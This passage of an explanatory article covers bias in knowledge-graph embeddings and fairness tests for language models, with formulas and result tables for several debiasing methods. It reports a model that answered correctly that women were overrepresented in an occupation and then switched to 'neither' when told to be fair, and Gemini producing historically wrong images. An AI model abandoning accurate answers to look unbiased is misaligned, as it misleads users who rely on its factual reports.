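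Radstok and colleagues cite a finding that more than 75% of people in Freebase have no known nationality. If a model filled in all of these, its guesses would outnumber the recorded values by at least three to one. Any guess based partly on occupation, such as "British" for a mathematician, would strengthen the link between that occupation and nationality. Operators can prevent this by marking predictions as inferred and leaving them out of later training data.

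### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

Removing group differences can make a system wrong about the world. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse Nazis and recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. A system that treated all groups alike also could not report that a group is underrepresented in a profession, which people need to know if they want to change it.

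Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise differences when they should. Descriptive questions ask about facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative questions ask for a value judgement, such as whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half do not. They used two measures:

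difference awareness = correct group chosen ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct group chosen where the groups differ ÷ (that number + times either group was chosen where they do not)

A model that always chose "no difference" would score 0 on the first measure. A model that always chose a group, and chose the correct one whenever there was a difference, would score 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

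Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. In one case, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the normative questions into two stages, first asking ten models whether the situation justified treating groups differently and then asking for the answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness of the five prompting methods compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But it partly replaced the error of ignoring relevant differences with the error of treating groups differently without justification. On the occupation questions, GPT-5.6 Luna classified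 different treatment as justified 96.7% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%, so at most 53.3% of its first-stage answers could have been right.

The first two steps of the accuracy defence are descriptive, but calling an association "acceptable" is a normative judgement that those steps don't establish. For example, a figure that correctly answers a question about lawyers can still be a bad reason to reject one.

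### Who chooses what to remove

Keidar and colleagues argue that developers who choose sensitive attributes by hand may overlook some, such as postcodes or given names. Their system scores every common relation, and the user decides which ones to treat as sensitive. For Wikidata, they suggest removing the influence of given names but keeping "sport" despite its high score, because it relates directly to a person's job.

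However, whether nationality or gender looks like the higher priority depends on the measure. In the Freebase results with TransE, nationality had the largest gap in predicted occupations (0.280, against 0.127 for gender), but its nudge score was less than half that for gender (0.724 against 1.566).

*Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, by Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018), called for social as well as technical solutions to bias. Keidar and colleagues report the group's warning that debiasing follows social norms and risks becoming censorship, and hope that numerical scores will reduce this risk. Scores can make debiasing decisions easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide which differences are unwanted. Leaving the vectors alone is also a choice, since it preserves the effects of editors' decisions about whom to record.

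### Subtracting the group direction

Bourli removes the difference between two groups from each occupation's vector after training. If u is the direction A − B scaled to length 1,

new occupation vector = o − λ × (o · u) × u

The number λ sets how much to remove, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). In the Mira Tolan example, u is (0, 1), so full removal changes "economist" from (4, 4) to (4, 0). The dot-product score for economist is then 16 for newcomers from both ethnic groups, instead of 28 for one and 12 for the other. Full removal eliminates the whole difference between the groups, whether or not it reflects a real occupational difference.

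Bourli found that, after full removal, the average projection onto the group difference was zero for every set of occupations. This result proves little about the method, because the new projection, (1 − λ) × (o · u), is zero at λ = 1 for any vectors. Her clustering test is more informative. After she removed 80% of the projection, groups of similar occupations became more balanced, but many still leaned strongly towards one nationality or ethnic group. Part of the projection remained, and facts such as birthplace and language may also have preserved the difference in other directions.

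Bourli measured accuracy as the proportion of tests in which the correct answer ranked in the top five, using the 20 most skewed occupations in a Freebase sample.

| | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, TransE | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Nationality, TransH | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity, TransE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Ethnicity, TransH | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

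Full removal lowered accuracy by one point for nationality and by five to seven points for ethnicity. These tests use facts from the same graph, so a model can score well by reproducing the editors' selection as well as by getting real people right. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the method removed a real occupational difference.

### Hiding nationality during training

Deleting every nationality and ethnicity triple before training is not enough, because other facts reveal the same information. In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) deleted the triples for gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality from a Freebase sample. A neural network could still predict people's nationality from their vectors with 69.0% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for always guessing the most common nationality.

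They therefore kept the triples and added a second goal to training. For each person, the model calculates a probability for each of the 30 most common nationalities. A penalty then pushes these probabilities towards equality:

penalty = sum of (1/30) × log((1/30) ÷ predicted probability)

The penalty is zero when all 30 are equally likely. It changes only the people's vectors, while ordinary training keeps the nationality vectors good at detecting nationality. The two goals conflict, and a weight sets the balance between them.

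Some predictions legitimately depend on these attributes, so Fisher and colleagues also trained a separate vector for each nationality, religion and so on. The model adds this vector back for approved relations and occupations. For example, it can use nationality to predict which languages someone speaks, or religion to predict that someone is a rabbi. The researchers approved 128 occupations for Freebase by hand and 1,411 for Wikidata, mostly automatically.

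The table shows the results with these added vectors. Accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score when a correct answer gets 1 for first place, ½ for second place and so on. The other columns show how often a neural network could recover the attribute from people's vectors.

| Graph | Accuracy before, after | Nationality: most common guess, before, after | Ethnicity: most common guess, before, after |
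|---|---|---|---|
| Small Freebase sample | 0.680, 0.679 | 59.4%, 79.9%, 59.4% | 14.2%, 53.4%, 16.6% |
| Large Freebase sample | 0.684, 0.684 | 38.0%, 84.4%, 43.5% | 22.7%, 68.6%, 43.1% |
| Wikidata | 0.493, 0.495 | 23.9%, 74.9%, 64.4% | 26.9%, 80.5%, 73.8% |

The method worked well on the small sample and barely reduced accuracy. On Wikidata, accuracy was unchanged, but the method left most of the information in place, so removing all of it might still reduce accuracy. Fisher and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty for Wikidata but did not test one because of the computation required. The accuracy figures also cover every kind of fact, so accuracy on occupations could have fallen more than they show.

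### Adding and deleting facts

Du and colleagues changed the graph, but only for gender. In the experiment described earlier, they added artificial people of an occupation's less common gender, up to 10,000, to make up half the difference between the numbers of men and women. This had little effect on some occupations, such as actor, where the error gap moved only from −0.0767 to −0.0653. Their other method deleted the triples that most influenced an occupation's gap.

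The main results don't report link-prediction accuracy for either method, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. Adding invented people preserves the existing facts, but those people have to be kept out of any published graph. Deletion removes true facts, many of them about people's occupations. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody could balance US presidents by gender without inventing women or deleting men.

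### A test on Western and non-Western people

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) tested correction methods with nationality (Western or non-Western) as the sensitive attribute. Graph neural networks classified people in two knowledge graphs, YAGO and DBpedia, as working either in arts and entertainment or in politics, government, education and academia.

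The first row below gives the difference between the two groups in the recorded data, calculated from Sasaki's counts. The other rows show accuracy and the gap in predicted rates for the uncorrected model and three correction methods. FairGNN uses adversarial training, FairSIN tries to neutralise the sensitive attribute, and FairDrop deletes some links between people.

| | YAGO: accuracy, gap | DBpedia: accuracy, gap |
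|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | –, 2.1 points | –, 12.5 points |
| No correction | 69.9%, 24.4 points | 54.9%, 10.0 points |
| FairGNN | 66.5%, 18.8 points | 56.7%, 13.9 points |
| FairSIN | 71.1%, 22.1 points | 60.0%, 18.0 points |
| FairDrop | 61.6%, 12.5 points | 56.0%, 7.1 points |

In YAGO, the uncorrected model produced a gap almost 12 times as large as the recorded one. FairDrop halved the gap, which brought the predictions closer to the recorded proportions of the groups but lowered accuracy for individuals by eight points. In DBpedia, FairDrop also reduced the gap, but this moved the predictions further from the recorded difference. Both reductions count as improvements on Sasaki's measure because its target is always zero.

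The DBpedia results are weak evidence because none of these methods reached 61% accuracy, which is what always choosing politics or academia would achieve for the people there with a recorded nationality and field. The choice of when to stop training also affected the gap in knowledge graphs almost as much as the choice of method, so a study that tests only one stopping rule could credit a method with an improvement that came from the rule.

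### Can a method remove only the residual?

None of these methods is designed to keep the real occupational difference. Bourli's λ removes the same fraction of every association. Fisher and colleagues let users replace the equal probabilities with another target, but the same target applies to everyone, so the method still hides each person's nationality. Their list of approved occupations either allows an attribute or excludes it, so it can't limit an association to the strength that census data support.

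Bourli's method could be adapted by choosing a different λ for each occupation:

λ = residual ÷ association score

In the earlier regression example, economist had a score of 0.17 and a residual of 0.078. Setting λ to 0.46 would lower its score to 0.092, the value the regression line predicts. Translator had a negative residual, so its λ would be −0.44 and its score would rise. With dot-product TransE, these corrections would remove exactly the measured residuals. However, a residual is only a rough measure of bias, and the corrections would leave group information in other directions.

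Another option is to give recorded people different weights in training:

weight = occupation's share of the group's workforce ÷ its share of the group's people in the graph

In the engineering example, each engineer from country A would get a weight of 10 and each engineer from country B a weight of 2.5. The weighted rates would then be 2% and 1%, as in the real workforce. Weighting corrects for selection without adding fictional people or removing real ones, but training could still amplify the difference. It also requires official figures and enough recorded people, which rules it out for many ethnic groups.

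Vectors corrected in either way would suit questions about who does which work, but an employer ranking applicants would still need to keep nationality out of the decision. One model could serve both purposes by using Fisher and colleagues' separate attribute vectors to hide nationality by default and add it back only for tasks that need it.
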